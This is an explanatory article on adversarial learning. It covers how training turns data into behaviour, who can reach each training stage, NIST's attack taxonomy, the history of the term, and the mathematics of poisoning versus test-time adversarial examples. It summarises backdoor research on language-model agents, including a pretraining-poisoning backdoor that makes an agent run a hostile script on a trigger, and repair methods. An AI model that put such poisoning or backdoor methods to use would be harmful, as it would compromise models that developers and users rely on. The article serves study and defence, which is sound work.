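# Adversarial learning: how attackers manipulate the training of machine-learning models

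## How a model is trained, and which parts of training an attacker can reach

In adversarial learning, an attacker interferes with a model's training so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker might post false text on a public website, mislabel images, rate a chatbot's answers dishonestly, alter software, or send corrupted parameters to a shared training run. Such attacks are possible because an algorithm derives a modern model's behaviour from examples, so anyone who supplies some of the examples has some influence on the result. The amount of influence depends on how training turns examples into behaviour and on who can change something at each stage.

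### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, the parameters are mainly weights. A weight is the strength of a connection between two of the network's simple processing units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Training adjusts these strengths when the model makes mistakes.

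The training algorithm measures how bad a mistake is with the loss, a number that is small when the model's output is close to the wanted output and large when it is far away. The gradient shows how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step with more examples.

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the step. Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in hundreds of euros, by multiplying the number of rooms by a parameter *w*, which currently stands at 2. A training example describes a flat with 3 rooms and a rent of 9. The model predicts 2 × 3 = 6. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is (6 − 9)² = 9, and its gradient with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. The minus sign means that a larger *w* would lower the loss. If the step size,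 or learning rate, is 0.01, then

new *w* = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18.

The prediction for this flat is now 6.54, and the loss has fallen from 9 to about 6.05.

Now suppose someone changes the recorded rent (the example's label) from 9 to 3. The gradient becomes +18 and *w* falls to 1.82. The update is computed the same way whether or not the rent is correct. Real training averages the gradients of many examples, which reduces the effect of one false label. If a batch holds 99 correct copies of this example and one altered copy, the average gradient is −17.64 and *w* rises to 2.1764 instead of 2.18. An attacker therefore gains more from examples that honest data doesn't contradict, though an attacker who can write to *w* directly doesn't need examples.

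Language models learn by the same kind of step. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 2.3 for a probability of 10 per cent and about 0.7 for 50 per cent. Training on a false sentence from a web page makes the model assign slightly higher probabilities to that sentence's words in similar contexts.

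### The stages of building a language model

Developers build a language model in stages, using data from different places for each stage. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer starts with random parameters and trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications.

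Most companies keep their pretraining data private, so the fullest accounts come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which was released with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, selected from a pool of over 9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code from GitHub, scientific preprints, Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Their copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so later edits could not have entered these late-2025 models through it. The team also graded web pages for quality and repeated the better ones. In one example they plot, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are dropped and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. A poisoned page with a high enough grade would presumably also appear seven times.

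Ettinger and colleagues then continued training on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, a stage they call midtraining. More than half of this material was synthetic, meaning that other models had generated it. Some of the synthetic material was based on text that people had written on the web. Question-and-answer material derived from Reddit made up 5.9 per cent of the mix, and material derived from Wikipedia another 3 per cent. A claim that an attacker planted in the original text may or may not survive the rewriting.

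Post-training comes next and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to produce such answers. People or other models can write the answers. The Olmo team's collection, for example, includes synthetic examples with long passages of step-by-step reasoning. Bengio and colleagues call post-training highly labour-intensive, though they note that synthetic data is reducing the labour.

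Training on human preferences works less directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt and people rank or compare them. A separate reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. A dishonest rater therefore corrupts the reward model first, and that model then scores answers the rater never saw. Direct preference optimisation, which takes less computation, trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. Some developers also use another language model to judge answers, which may pass on that model's biases. In production, developers keep updating the preference data and the reward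 models, so raters have more than one chance to influence the result.

Reinforcement learning can also work without human opinion. For mathematics and programming tasks, a program checks the model's answer, and the model receives a reward if the answer passes. The data for this stage consists of tasks and the means of checking them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book about this kind of training, stresses that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. If a behaviour never occurs during training, corrupted rewards cannot by themselves bring it out, and honest rewards cannot directly penalise it. The book also says that developers often skip preference tuning when they train for checkable tasks. Ettinger and colleagues used it for their reasoning model, however, and report gains from each of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement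 learning. An outsider who plants something in the pretraining data therefore can't be sure which stages will follow.

Commercial developers disclose less than this. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what they make public about their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists sources including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from the company's own crawler, private third-party datasets, ChatGPT and Codex users' conversations (subject to their privacy settings), and data that vendors and experienced professionals made for training. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, but its training data includes text generated by GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus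 5, lists a similar range of sources and adds datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, user feedback, and data from employees' use of internal models.

These documents show that web authors, users and contractors all contribute to leading models, but they give much less detail about exactly where an attacker could get in. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. This keeps useful information from attackers, but also from anyone outside the company who wants to check for poisoned pages.

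### Federated learning

Unlike the training described so far, federated learning does not require the developer to gather all the data in one place. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, keep their own data and jointly train a model. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains it on local data and returns an update, which is the change that this training made to the parameters. The server combines the updates into a new model and begins the next round. This helps when the data is private, but the server cannot inspect the examples behind an update. Honest updates also differ from one another because the clients have different data. For example, one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly the elderly. Unlike a web author, a client submits changes to the parameters, and a malicious client need not derive those changes from any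 real data.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Saying that an attack works means little without saying what the attacker wanted, knew and could change. The usual vocabulary for this comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks along these lines.

NIST's taxonomy groups attackers' goals by the kind of damage they cause. An attack on availability disrupts other people's reliable use of the system, for example by making a classifier too inaccurate to be useful. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs that serve the attacker. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, such as training records or the model's weights. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, enabling misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions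 the owner has placed on the system's outputs. Manipulated training can serve more than one of these goals. Poisoned data might train a chatbot to stop refusing requests that contain a particular word, which would enable misuse.

Attackers' knowledge of the system they target ranges from full to none. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. Researchers study this attacker mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can learn by sending queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

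Knowing how a model was trained is different from being able to influence its training. Anyone can study Olmo 3's published training data, but nobody can use that knowledge to alter the finished training run. Conversely, a contractor who writes training examples for a company may influence its model without knowing how large the model is.

Vassilev and colleagues list the relevant capabilities as follows.

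- **Training data control.** The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples, which is data poisoning.
- **Label limit.** This entry is a restriction: the attacker controls examples but not their labels. In the rent example, such an attacker could choose which flats enter the data while an honest clerk recorded the rents.
- **Model control.** The attacker changes parameters, either directly or through malicious updates in federated learning.
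- **Source code control.** The attacker alters the learning algorithm or something it relies on, such as a random number generator or an open-source library.
- **Testing data control.** The attacker changes the inputs of the finished model.
- **Query access.** The attacker submits inputs and reads the outputs.

Query access on its own is harmless to training. But where a company trains on its users' conversations, a query can later become a training example, so an attacker with query access may also gain some control over the training data.

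Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, give a worked example of a full specification. Their attacker wants an agent, here a language model that runs commands on a computer, to download and run a hostile script whenever a certain trigger appears, and to behave normally otherwise. This kind of behaviour is called a backdoor. The attacker knows nothing about the architecture, the rest of the training data, the training infrastructure or how the developer will deploy the agent. The attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1 per cent of the total. In the researchers' corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is 100 million tokens, which is a large amount of text for one person.

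Hu and colleagues study two backdoor triggers, one of which requires control of only some training data. This trigger is a file path that contains the name of the targeted company, and the victim's own machine supplies such paths in ordinary work. The other is an odd string of characters that the attacker must plant where the agent will read it. Vassilev and colleagues write in the NIST report that backdoor attacks require control of both training data and test inputs, which is true for the string but not for the file path.

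### Who can reach which stage

The table shows who could attempt a change at each stage of training, but not whether the change would survive filtering or have any effect.

| Stage | Who can reach it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | Web authors, owners of crawled sites, dataset suppliers | Part of the data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Contractors, users whose conversations the developer reuses, suppliers of synthetic data | Requests and the answers to imitate |
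| Training on preferences | Raters, users who submit feedback | Comparisons, which act as labels |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Suppliers of tasks and checking programs | Tasks and rewards |
| Any stage | Insiders, suppliers of software or pretrained models | Data, source code or parameters, depending on their access |
| Federated rounds | Clients | Their own data and the updates they send |
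| Use of the finished model | Users, authors of documents that the system reads | Test inputs |

It is debatable how exposed post-training is to attackers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may deliberately draw instruction data and human feedback from a large number of participants, and both OpenAI and Anthropic list user data among their sources. Hu and colleagues treat post-training data as usually privately curated and safe. This assumption is sensible for their purpose because it makes the attacker's task harder, but it is too optimistic as a description of the industry. Although private curation lets a company discard suspicious contributions, it doesn't ensure that the contributors can be trusted.

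There are fewer suppliers than web authors, but each can do more. According to Vassilev and colleagues, different organisations often carry out data collection, training and application development for generative AI, and developers commonly build on models from third parties. A supplier of such a model chooses its parameters directly, and the customer may have no record of the data behind them. An insider at the developer can have comparable power and may also know the filters that a poisoned example has to pass. A federated client has less access than an insider but more than a web author. It has no access to the server's code or other clients' data, but it can directly influence the parameters in every round for which the server selects it.

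## What adversarial learning means

Most of the people who can reach a model's training have no wish to harm it. What they do becomes adversarial learning only when it meets three conditions:

1. Someone acts as an adversary, that is, deliberately and against the wishes of whoever is responsible for the training.
2. Before the model is finished, this person changes something that goes into it, such as data, labels, feedback, code or parameters.
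3. The person intends the finished model to behave differently as a result.

The conditions concern what the attacker does and intends, so a failed attack still counts, such as planting a poisoned web page that the developer's filter discards. The attacker doesn't have to lie or break the law. Repeating a true sentence on thousands of pages to shift a model's answers against the developer's wishes would qualify.

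### Cases near the boundary

Suppose the clerk in the rent example types 3 instead of 9 by mistake. The gradient and the damage to the model are the same as if a saboteur had typed it, but this isn't an attack because nobody intended the damage. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

The exclusion matters more to an investigator than to someone designing a defence. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a theoretical paper first presented in 1988, Kearns and Li used an imaginary adversary to represent faulty teachers, unreliable transmission equipment and broken hardware, because they didn't want to assume that errors come in a convenient form. An algorithm that tolerates a given rate of errors chosen by the adversary also tolerates accidents at that rate. But tolerating accidents at that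 rate doesn't guarantee that it can withstand an attacker, who can pick the errors that do the most harm.

An illustrator who alters her own pictures, perhaps with a tool such as Nightshade, so that image generators trained on them go wrong meets all three conditions. Many people would say she is defending herself against a company that took her work without asking, and they may be right. The definition doesn't settle who is at fault, because "adversary" describes only her relation to the people training the model. She would also qualify if she only wanted to stop the model from learning her style, because that would still change how the finished model behaves. A website owner who blocks the developer's crawler removes data from training but doesn't usually qualify, because the owner usually just wants the work left out and doesn't care how the model turns out.

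An insider often has permission to change the training data, so a definition based on unauthorised access would miss some of the most capable attackers. An engineer who secretly adds examples that make a hiring model favour graduates of her old university is an adversary because she is acting against her employer's wishes. If the management had ordered the same examples, nobody would be interfering with the training, and the rejected applicants' complaint would be about the company's aims. Who counts as an adversary can also depend on whose training is at issue. If the company sells the model to a customer who fine-tunes it, and the management hides the preference and intends it to survive the fine-tuning, then the management is attacking the customer's model.

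Attacks through code are also hard to classify. A supplier who alters a training library so that it quietly skips certain examples changes what the model learns. A password-stealing program hidden in the same library is ordinary malware, because it has no effect on the model. Vassilev and colleagues similarly leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. But they count it as model poisoning when suppliers of model technology add malicious code to a model, even though such code may not change any parameters. Under the three conditions, this code is adversarial learning if it is meant to change the model's outputs, and malware if it only does something else to the customer's computer.

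### Where the phrase comes from

Research on learners that face an adversary is older than the phrase "adversarial learning". Leslie Valiant proposed an influential mathematical model of learning in 1984, and Kearns and Li credit him with beginning the study of malicious errors in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985).

In Valiant's model, a learner requests random examples of a concept, such as spam, and of things outside it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule with an error rate below ε on each kind. In the malicious version, each request returns a correct random example with probability 1 − β and whatever the adversary chooses with probability β. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the concept, the distributions of the examples and the learner's current internal state. For many kinds of concept, Kearns and Li proved upper limits on the β that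 any algorithm can tolerate. At β = ½ learning is impossible, because the labels are no more informative than coin flips.

This adversary attacks only the training, and the model's error is measured on untampered examples. The adversary wants the finished model to be wrong too often but, unlike the backdoor attacker of the previous section, doesn't want it to do anything in particular.

Work on spam filters in the 2000s started from the other end. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier learns a filter from a training set. Adversary then disguises spam messages at a cost, for example one unit for every word added. If the filter would block message *x*, Adversary looks for the cheapest altered message *x*′ that it would let through, and makes the change only if

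cost of changing *x* to *x*′ < gain from getting the message through.

A spammer won't disguise an advertisement so thoroughly that it stops selling anything. The classifier can predict the spammer's disguises and adjust by checking whether each innocent-looking message could be disguised spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. In one setting, a standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any tampering. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the standard filter missed all 481, while the adjusted filter missed 93. The adjusted filter had an advantage, however, because it had been given the spammer's costs and method of choosing words. More important for the meaning of the phrase, their game is about test-time attacks, since they explicitly assumed that Adversary had not tampered with the training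 set.

The following year, Lowd and Meek (2005) used the phrase as the title of a paper, *Adversarial Learning*. They objected that real spammers don't have the perfect knowledge of the filter that Dalvi and colleagues had assumed, and asked how much an attacker could find out by sending messages and watching which ones the filter blocked. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the accepted one until it gets through. This shows that the last feature changed affects the filter. The attacker then sends more messages to measure how much each of the other features matters relative to that one, and alters the feature that gives the largest effect relative to how undesirable the change is for the attacker.

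Lowd and Meek proved that this works efficiently against linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score for the features and compare it with a threshold. When features can take any numerical value, the attacker can find a disguise arbitrarily close to the smallest one that works, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When features are simply present or absent, like words in an email, and all changes count equally, the attacker is guaranteed to find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The "learning" in *Adversarial Learning* refers to the attacker learning how to get past a finished model, which stays unchanged throughout.

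### Causative and exploratory attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) separates causative attacks, which alter the training process by influencing the training data, from exploratory attacks. An exploratory attack does not alter training but uses other means, such as probing the system or analysing it offline, to discover information. Lowd and Meek's attacker is exploratory, and the adversary of Valiant and of Kearns and Li is causative. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes the two types, in plainer terms, as manipulation of training data and exploitation of the classifier.

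Barreno and colleagues use an intrusion detection system, which labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion, as their running example. They also divide attacks into integrity and availability attacks, a distinction NIST also uses, and place them on a continuous range from targeted at particular cases to indiscriminate. An attacker who trains the system to overlook one chosen exploit has carried out a targeted causative integrity attack. An attacker who corrupts it until it blocks so much legitimate traffic that the administrators switch it off has carried out an indiscriminate causative availability attack.

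Such attacks were more than theoretical at the time. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to research, also in 2006, on systems that generate signatures for computer worms, followed by work on spam filtering in 2008.

The distinction between causative and exploratory attacks is hardest to apply to a system that keeps learning while in use. Barreno and colleagues warned that such a system may make causative attacks easier, and that gradual ones may be difficult to detect. An attacker can also influence the system's training without trying to. Dalvi and colleagues played a repeated version of their game in which each round's filter learned from messages that the spammer had disguised in that round. Words that had made spam look innocent soon appeared in so much spam that they stopped working. The spammer dropped them, so they appeared less often in the spam used to train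 the next filter and became useful again. The filter's performance eventually alternated between two levels.

The spammer in that game changed the training data in every round but only wanted the current messages delivered, and so lacked the intention that adversarial learning requires. Someone else could send very similar messages, full of ordinary words, to make the filter treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. A defender couldn't reliably tell from a single message which goal the sender had.

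Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, restated the distinction as a game, which makes it more exact:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*.
2. The attacker, who may know *H*, chooses a procedure *A*(train) for tampering with training data and a procedure *A*(eval) for tampering with the data on which the model will be judged.
3. The algorithm learns a model *f* from the training data, including whatever *A*(train) has done to it.
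4. The defender compares *f*'s predictions with the right answers on the evaluation data, including whatever *A*(eval) has done to that.

An exploratory attacker uses only *A*(eval). A causative attacker uses *A*(train) and may also use *A*(eval). The backdoor triggered by an odd string of characters, for example, needs both.

The attacker in this game can change only data, which suited the spam filters and network monitors of the time. The game doesn't cover two kinds of attack in the modern category. A supplier who tampers with training code changes *H* after the defender thinks they have chosen it, and a malicious client in federated learning can change *f* without altering the training data. "Causative", as Barreno and colleagues use it, is therefore narrower than adversarial learning as the three conditions define it.

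Meanwhile, the phrase came to cover both causative and exploratory attacks. Barreno and colleagues listed "adversarial learning" as a keyword for their 2006 paper on both kinds. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues listed it again when they returned to the taxonomy in 2010, and used "secure learning" for algorithms that perform well under adversarial conditions. Huang and colleagues described adversarial machine learning as a field that studies attackers' abilities and designs algorithms to resist them. They also added attacks on privacy to the 2006 scheme. The 2025 NIST report has the same title and wide scope as their paper. In much of the literature, "adversarial learning" therefore refers to the whole field, and writers who mean only attacks on training tend to call them poisoning.

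### Two techniques with similar names

Developers use adversarial training to defend their own models against test-time attacks. They create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong, and train the model on them with the correct labels. The developers control the whole process and want the result, so there is no adversary in the sense of the definition.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into something like a picture of a face. The discriminator receives real and generated pictures and estimates which are real. The discriminator's loss falls as it gets better at telling them apart, while the generator's loss falls as the discriminator makes more mistakes about the generated pictures. "Adversarial" refers to these opposed losses. The developer sets up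 the contest to obtain a good generator, and no attacker is involved. Someone could still attack a GAN by poisoning its training data, as with any other model.

### How official schemes divide the ground

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, such as chatbots. For predictive systems, they divide most attacks into those during training and those after deployment. They class all the training attacks as poisoning, of either the data or the model, and this category is the closest official equivalent to adversarial learning. Their classification is less consistent for generative systems, where the chapter discusses data poisoning under supply-chain attacks, but the report's index lists it under attacks on availability and integrity and puts only model poisoning under the supply chain. NIST's web page for the report has a June 2025 notice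 about an error on one page of the index. Following the report's guidance is voluntary.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is organised by the steps of an intrusion, such as preparing resources, gaining initial access and keeping a foothold. It lists poisoning training data under both preparation and keeping a foothold, and compromising the AI supply chain under initial access. This arrangement helps security teams reconstruct an incident, but it is less useful for deciding whether something was a training-time attack, because one operation can need several entries.

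OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common security flaws in web applications, publishes a similar top ten for applications built on language models. The 2023 edition had an entry for training data poisoning. The 2025 edition widened this to "data and model poisoning" and kept a separate entry for the supply chain, so a backdoored model from a third party could fall under either. The wider entry also covers manipulation of embedding data, the lists of numbers that many applications use to look up relevant documents. If the embeddings are used only for lookup, tampering with them changes the input to a trained model but not its parameters. OWASP would class this as poisoning, but it would be a test-time attack under the definition used here.

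Unlike all of these, Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act is law. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Article 15(4) covers accidental errors and faults separately, which matches the distinction between contamination and attack.

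The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

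The Act and the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" differently. In Article 15(5) of the Act, it means manipulating pre-trained components used in training. In the NIST report, it also includes a malicious update in federated learning, which is neither a manipulated dataset nor a pre-trained component. The Act's general requirement of resilience probably still covers such an update, because the Act's list of what measures must include isn't presented as complete.

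Insiders are harder to classify. An engineer who poisons her employer's model isn't obviously an "unauthorised third party", and neither is a contractor the provider hired to write training examples. The list of attacks doesn't repeat that restriction, so a regulator could read it as covering insiders, while a provider could argue that the opening sentence limits everything after it. NIST's definitions avoid the problem because they are based on deliberate interference, regardless of who does it.

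## Training-time manipulation and test-time adversarial examples

A spammer who disguises a message to get past a trained filter has to solve a different mathematical problem from one who tampers with the filter's training data.

### The two optimisation problems

Let *F*(*x*; θ) be the output of a model with parameters θ for an input *x*, let *y* be the right answer, and let *L* be the loss. The test-time attacker's problem is to

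maximise *L*(*F*(*x*′; θ), *y*) over all *x*′ in *B*(*x*).

Here *x*′ is the altered input and *B*(*x*) is the set of altered inputs the attacker can choose from. For images, researchers often let *B*(*x*) contain every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a budget ε. A common budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale that image files use. An *x*′ that succeeds is called an adversarial example. The parameters θ stay the same throughout.

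The attacker can use gradients as the developer does, but takes them with respect to the input instead of the model's parameters. In the rent model, with *w* at 2, the flat with 3 rooms and a rent of 9 gave a gradient of −18 with respect to *w*. The gradient with respect to the number of rooms is 2 × (6 − 9) × 2 = −12, so reporting fewer rooms makes the prediction worse. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that increase the error and moves the input back into *B*(*x*) whenever a step leaves it.

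An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients can make adversarial examples for a substitute model and try them on the target. Real attackers may not use gradients at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

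For the training-time attacker, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write out the case of someone who wants the model to be as inaccurate as possible. The attacker chooses δ in *S* to

maximise the average of *L*(*F*(*x*; θ(δ)), *y*) over new cases (*x*, *y*),

where θ(δ) is the θ that minimises Σᵢ *L*(*F*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ; θ), *y*ᵢ).

The second line describes the defender's training. The pair (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) is the *i*-th training example, δᵢ is the attacker's change to it, and Σᵢ adds up the losses over the training set. Training produces the parameters θ(δ), which depend on the full list of changes, δ. The first line is the attacker's aim, measured on new, unaltered inputs. *S* is the set of changes the attacker can make. An attacker who adds examples instead of altering them chooses the extra pairs. An attacker who wants a particular error replaces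 the aim in the first line.

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation problem sits inside another. The attacker has to train a model on each δ to test it exactly, and improving δ using gradients requires tracing the effect of each change through all of training. The inner problem has an exact solution for some simple models, but Fowl and colleagues call the direct calculation intractable for neural networks, so attackers approximate it.

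When only a small share of the data is poisoned, there is a formula for what the inner problem does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, show that if a share *p* of the data is poisoned, the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a proper minimum, then

change in θ ≈ −*p* *H*⁻¹*g*.

In this formula, *g* is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned data minus the gradient on the clean data, both computed at the clean model's parameters. *H* is the curvature of the clean loss, which measures how strongly the clean data pulls the parameters back if they move. In the rent model, full training on the correct example gives *w* = 3. If a share *p* of the copies give the rent as 3 instead of 9, then *g* = 2 × (9 − 3) × 3 = 36 and *H* = 2 × 3² = 18, so *w* moves by −2*p*. With one false copy in a hundred, *w* ends at 2.98.

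### One filter attacked in both ways

Suppose a filter gives every item a score and blocks those that score at or above a threshold. Its training data has three benign items, scoring 1, 2 and 3, and three malicious items, scoring 7, 8 and 9. Training sets the threshold midway between the two groups' mean scores, at (2 + 8) / 2 = 5.

A test-time attacker rewrites an item that scores 7 until it scores 4.9, below the threshold of 5, and it gets through. The attack doesn't change the threshold, so the attacker has to rewrite the next item that scores 7 too.

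A training-time attacker who wants items that score 7 to pass unaltered works backwards from the defender's formula. The threshold has to exceed 7, and since the malicious mean is 8, the benign mean has to exceed 6. Suppose the attacker can add items that score 12 and get them labelled benign. Adding two raises the benign mean to 30 / 5 = 6 and the threshold to exactly 7, which isn't enough. Adding three raises the benign mean to 42 / 6 = 7 and the threshold to 7.5, so every item that scores 7 passes. Choosing which items to add is the outer problem, which contains the inner problem of computing the threshold.

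### Persistence, victims, timing and repair

The rewritten item benefits only its sender, and only once. Until someone retrains the filter, the higher threshold lets through every item that scores from 5 up to 7.5, including items from people who have never heard of the attacker. Everyone who relies on the filter or receives a copy of it is exposed.

Test-time attacks can sometimes be reused. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, where the same small change causes errors when added to most images, even on networks with different designs. But the attacker still has to add the change to each image they attack.

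The training-time attacker must act earlier and with less information. If the defender had 300 benign items with a mean of 2, the same three additions would move the threshold only to about 5.05. The attacker might learn this only after training, when it is too late to add more. A test-time attacker can keep trying as long as the model is in use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, some recent methods need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, even when the attacker sees only its answers.

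A defender looking for a test-time attack has to examine the inputs, while one looking for a training-time attack can examine the training data and the model. In the example, the poisoned filter's training errors are an obvious warning sign. It gets four of its nine training items wrong (the three added items and the malicious item that scores 7), whereas the clean filter got all six of its items right. A large neural network can fit the poisoned examples too, in which case it won't show these errors.

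Testing on trusted data helps when the damage is broad. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks on availability usually show up in standard accuracy measures. A small share of poison is harder to notice. Under the smooth conditions that Halder and colleagues assume, the loss on clean data generally grows with the square of the poisoned share. In the rent model, this loss rises from 0 to 0.0036 with 1 per cent of false copies and to 0.36 with 10 per cent. The pattern was less regular when Halder and colleagues trained language models similar to Olmo on partly corrupted text. The damage followed a non-integer power of the poisoned share, and the exponent changed with model size and training time.

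Blocking the rewritten item stops one test-time attack but leaves the weakness in place. A defender who knows which three items poisoned the filter can easily repair it by deleting them and recomputing the means, which brings the threshold back to 5. The developer of a large model may not know which examples are false, and retraining is expensive, so researchers also try to repair the finished parameters. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a two-step repair. The defender first trains in a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, meant to displace the unknown one, and then removes the harmless one. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest.

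### Adversarial examples used as poison

Fowl and colleagues found a way round the inner problem. They trained an ordinary model on clean data, froze its parameters, written θ*, and chose the changes δ to

maximise Σᵢ *L*(*F*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), *y*ᵢ).

This means solving the test-time problem once for every training image. The altered images kept their correct labels, and new models were trained on them from scratch.

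On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, a network trained on clean images classified 94.56 per cent of new images correctly. Training on images altered with a budget of 8/255 reduced this to 6.25 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 90.52 per cent. The attack also worked on network designs that the poisoner hadn't used. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a version of the attack that pushed each class towards one chosen wrong class cut accuracy from 66.56 to 3.57 per cent with a budget of only 4/255.

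Fowl and colleagues argue that the changes work because they are informative. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but it contains faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats. A network trained on such pictures with the label "dog" learns that cat patterns mean "dog", and then calls ordinary cats dogs. To test this, the researchers relabelled each altered picture with the wrong class that the frozen model assigned to it. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent.

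The same altered picture can therefore be used in either kind of attack. It is a test-time attack if the attacker shows the picture to a finished model, and data poisoning if the defender trains on it.

These results depend on the poisoner altering the whole training set. When 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, the network reached 85.34 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the 82.30 per cent it reached on those clean images alone. With half of them clean, the two figures were almost equal. A developer with a reasonable supply of clean data would therefore lose little more than the use of the poisoned images. The method is poorly suited to sabotage for this reason, but it is a plausible way for a social media company, for example, to make its users' photographs useless to scrapers. In a face recognition test where Fowl and colleagues altered only the protected people's pictures,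 the system's accuracy on those people fell from 86 to 8 per cent.

### Whether adversarial training stops poison

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial examples, as

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max *L*(*F*(*x*ᵢ′; θ), *y*ᵢ), where each maximum is over *x*ᵢ′ in *B*(*x*ᵢ).

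The defender finds the permitted version of each training input that most increases the model's loss, trains on it and repeats this as the model changes. Each round of training therefore includes solving the attacker's problem. Poisoning reverses this nesting, since the attacker solves the training problem as part of designing the attack.

Adversarial training works fairly well against the poison of Fowl and colleagues. It brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back up to 83.01 per cent, while none of the other defences they tried got above 25 per cent. This makes sense because the clean version of each picture lies within the perturbation budget of the poisoned one, so the model learns to classify both the same way. However, adversarial training also considerably reduced one network's accuracy on clean ImageNet data, from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent.

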